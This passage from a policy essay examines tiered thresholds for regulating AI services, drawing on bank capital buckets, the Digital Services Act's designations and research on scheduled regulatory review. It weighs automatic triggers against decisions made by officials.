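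Regulators could also collect reports from victims. Caputo and colleagues expect existing systems for reporting cyberattacks to reveal how AI is changing those attacks, probably through minor attacks on poorly defended targets before major ones. Neither these reports nor the fraud losses that banks record depend on the tier of the tool used. Banks and police could also ask victims which app or service the criminal seems to have used. Many victims would not know, but investigators could follow up a small random sample of cases.

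### Steps instead of a single threshold

Suppose an app has 44 million users and could gain 2 million more, each worth €10 a year. If duties costing €50 million a year begin at 45 million users, adding those users would bring in €20 million and cost €50 million. The company has good reason to stop growing or to divide the app in two. If the same duties arrive in five steps of €10 million each, at 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55 million users, growing triggers only one more step, and the company gains €10 million a year. But an app with 20 million users would then pay €10 million a year instead of nothing.

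Financial regulators use steps of this kind for the world's most important banks. Every November the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, publishes a list of these banks based on a weighted score of 13 indicators in five categories: size, connections with other institutions, how easily other banks could take over the bank's services, complexity, and cross-border business. Banks above a minimum score go into one of five buckets. A bank needs extra capital of 1 per cent in the lowest bucket, 1.5 per cent in the second and 2 per cent in the third, according to S&P Global (2025).

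The latest list, dated 25 November 2026, contains 29 banks. BNP Paribas moved up from the second bucket to the third, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down from the second to the first. The business news service 第一财经 reports in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) that complexity contributed most to changes in the scores, and that size has mattered less in recent years. JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth bucket and the fifth is empty, so even the highest-scoring bank would need more capital if its score rose far enough. Supervisors also have some discretion. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks*, a bank can be in a bucket even though its score is above or below the relevant threshold.

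A comparable score for AI services could combine the number of users, the number of businesses that depend on the service, and its use for sensitive subjects such as health or voting. The weights would be open to dispute, and AI companies have no agreed way to count a conversation about health, whereas banks report most of their indicators in money.

Steps do not prevent manipulation either. Some bank indicators record a position on the last day of the year, so a bank can lower its score by reducing its activity for a few days, which is called window-dressing. Because the scores are relative, window-dressing also raises the scores of banks that do not do it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has considered requiring averages over the year. The banking association IIF (2024) welcomed better data but called the possibility of window-dressing the scores "remote", since single indicators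 have little influence on the total.

Averages are harder to manipulate, but they lag behind growth. If a service's user count doubles every six months, it will have about 62 million users by the time its six-month average reaches 45 million.

The lower steps should impose duties that are useful before anyone knows the remedy, such as keeping records, reporting use, and testing for one named harm. Even a duty to study a product can drive firms out of the market, as the FDA's study orders did with mesh. That was probably a good result, but a regulator who wants only information should keep the cost of supplying it low.

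### Moving down again

A trigger for moving a system to a higher tier should allow for measurement error. Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, so that a borderline system is not placed in too low a tier. The buffer should be larger where measurements are less certain and where the possible harm is more severe. If the law sets the limit at €10 million a month in losses, and the estimate may be 30 per cent too low, officials would act when the estimate reaches €7 million.

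If the same figure also applied to leaving the tier, a product whose estimated losses varied between €6 million and €8 million would keep entering and leaving. Its provider would repeatedly set up and drop the required procedures, and customers could not be sure which rules applied. A lower threshold for leaving, such as losses below €5 million for a full year, prevents this. The Digital Services Act uses the same threshold for entry and exit and relies on its one-year waiting period instead.

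A better reason for caution is that, when the trigger measures harm, the duty itself may be keeping the harm low. If a consent check cuts the losses from a voice-cloning app from €10 million a month to €2 million, an official who removed the check because losses were low would bring them back. Before moving such a product to a lower tier, the regulator needs evidence of what would happen without the duty. It could lift the duty for a randomly chosen part of the market and compare the losses, if any extra harm would be small and the company could repay it.

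User counts do not raise this problem to the same degree, because duties to assess and report risks rarely drive many users away. The same is true of bank scores, because holding more capital does not in itself make a bank look smaller or simpler. A lower score is therefore real evidence that the bank has become less important. When a bank moves to a lower bucket, the lower requirement applies at once unless national authorities delay it. A higher requirement applies only about 14 months after the list comes out, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). Banks need time to raise capital, but an AI provider can start counting complaints much sooner.

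A waiting period makes sense for a product that has changed, but not for one that officials misjudged from the start. The Commission placed the streaming site Stripchat in the top tier in December 2023 and removed it in May 2025. The company has still asked an EU court to annul the original decision, saying new data show that it never had enough users to qualify (Brandstätter (2025), in *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). If Stripchat is right, it was subject to needless duties for about 17 months. A law could keep the waiting period for services that shrink and add a quick correction for those that can prove a counting error.

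### Automatic triggers or official decisions

Critics of automatic triggers can point to most of the mistakes described so far. A number can be a poor measure of harm, as Wikipedia's experience in Britain suggests. Companies can stay just below a threshold, and publicity can inflate a count, as happened with the reports on mesh in 2013. Thresholds can also become outdated. The Commission must adjust the 45 million threshold if the EU's population changes by at least 5 per cent from its 2020 level, but no such formula adjusts the AI Act's threshold for computing power as algorithms improve. An official can consider all of this and hear the company's side before deciding.

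But an official can also do nothing. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 American initiatives that were supposed to keep old rules up to date. Only five had both an advance commitment to re-evaluate a policy and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that purpose, a combination they call planned adaptation. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used a study to revise one.

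The most developed of the five concerns air pollution. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. Agency scientists summarise the evidence on a pollutant, outside specialists check the summary, and policy officials then decide whether to change the standard. Congress also funded years of research on airborne particles to inform the coming reviews. As studies linked smaller particles more strongly to disease, the agency went from regulating the total amount of particles to regulating only those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later added limits for those smaller than 2.5. But it regularly missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders.

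All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rules. American air safety is the clearest case. Cargo doors on some DC-10s failed in flight in 1974, and critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting the accident investigators' recommendations. Congress then made the investigators independent. The authorities have since carried out over 80 per cent of the investigators' more than 10,000 safety recommendations.

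McCray and colleagues describe their survey as preliminary, and they selected the five for their procedures, not for a proven record of saving more lives. They also acknowledge that agencies have reasons to be reluctant. Firms may ask why they should obey a rule that the agency might soon relax, frequent changes can look like weakness, and reviews use money that agencies need for new rules. But they argue that a scheduled review creates a demand for evidence, because nobody has much reason to pay for research on a decision that everyone regards as permanent.

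Planned adaptation has been defined as a commitment to review a rule, combined with a programme to gather evidence for the review. The EU AI Act meets only the first half of this definition. It requires the Commission to review Annex III every year, but no programme produces evidence on aggregate harm in time for that review. The Commission also both assesses the evidence and decides what to propose. An independent body could publish its own estimates of aggregate harm before each review, and the law could require the Commission to respond to them.

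Critics of automatic triggers are right that a single number is not enough to justify the most expensive duties, which the delay calculation shows need strong evidence. Their objections are weaker if the trigger only opens a review and starts record-keeping, because a false alarm then does little harm. To keep providers from benefiting from delay, a legislature could also set a deadline for the review and specify what happens if officials miss it. For example, the product might have to meet one further duty, such as a consent check, until the provider shows that it is unnecessary or the regulator decides otherwise.

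Such a rule could overwhelm the regulator. The Commission made only 25 designations in the first two and a half years of the Digital Services Act. If a lower threshold triggered 200 reviews at once and each took five officials six months, the work would occupy 500 officials for a year. The regulator would miss deadlines for lack of staff, and harmless products would become subject to duties by default. The legislature would have to pay for more staff or set the threshold high enough for the existing staff to finish the reviews on time.
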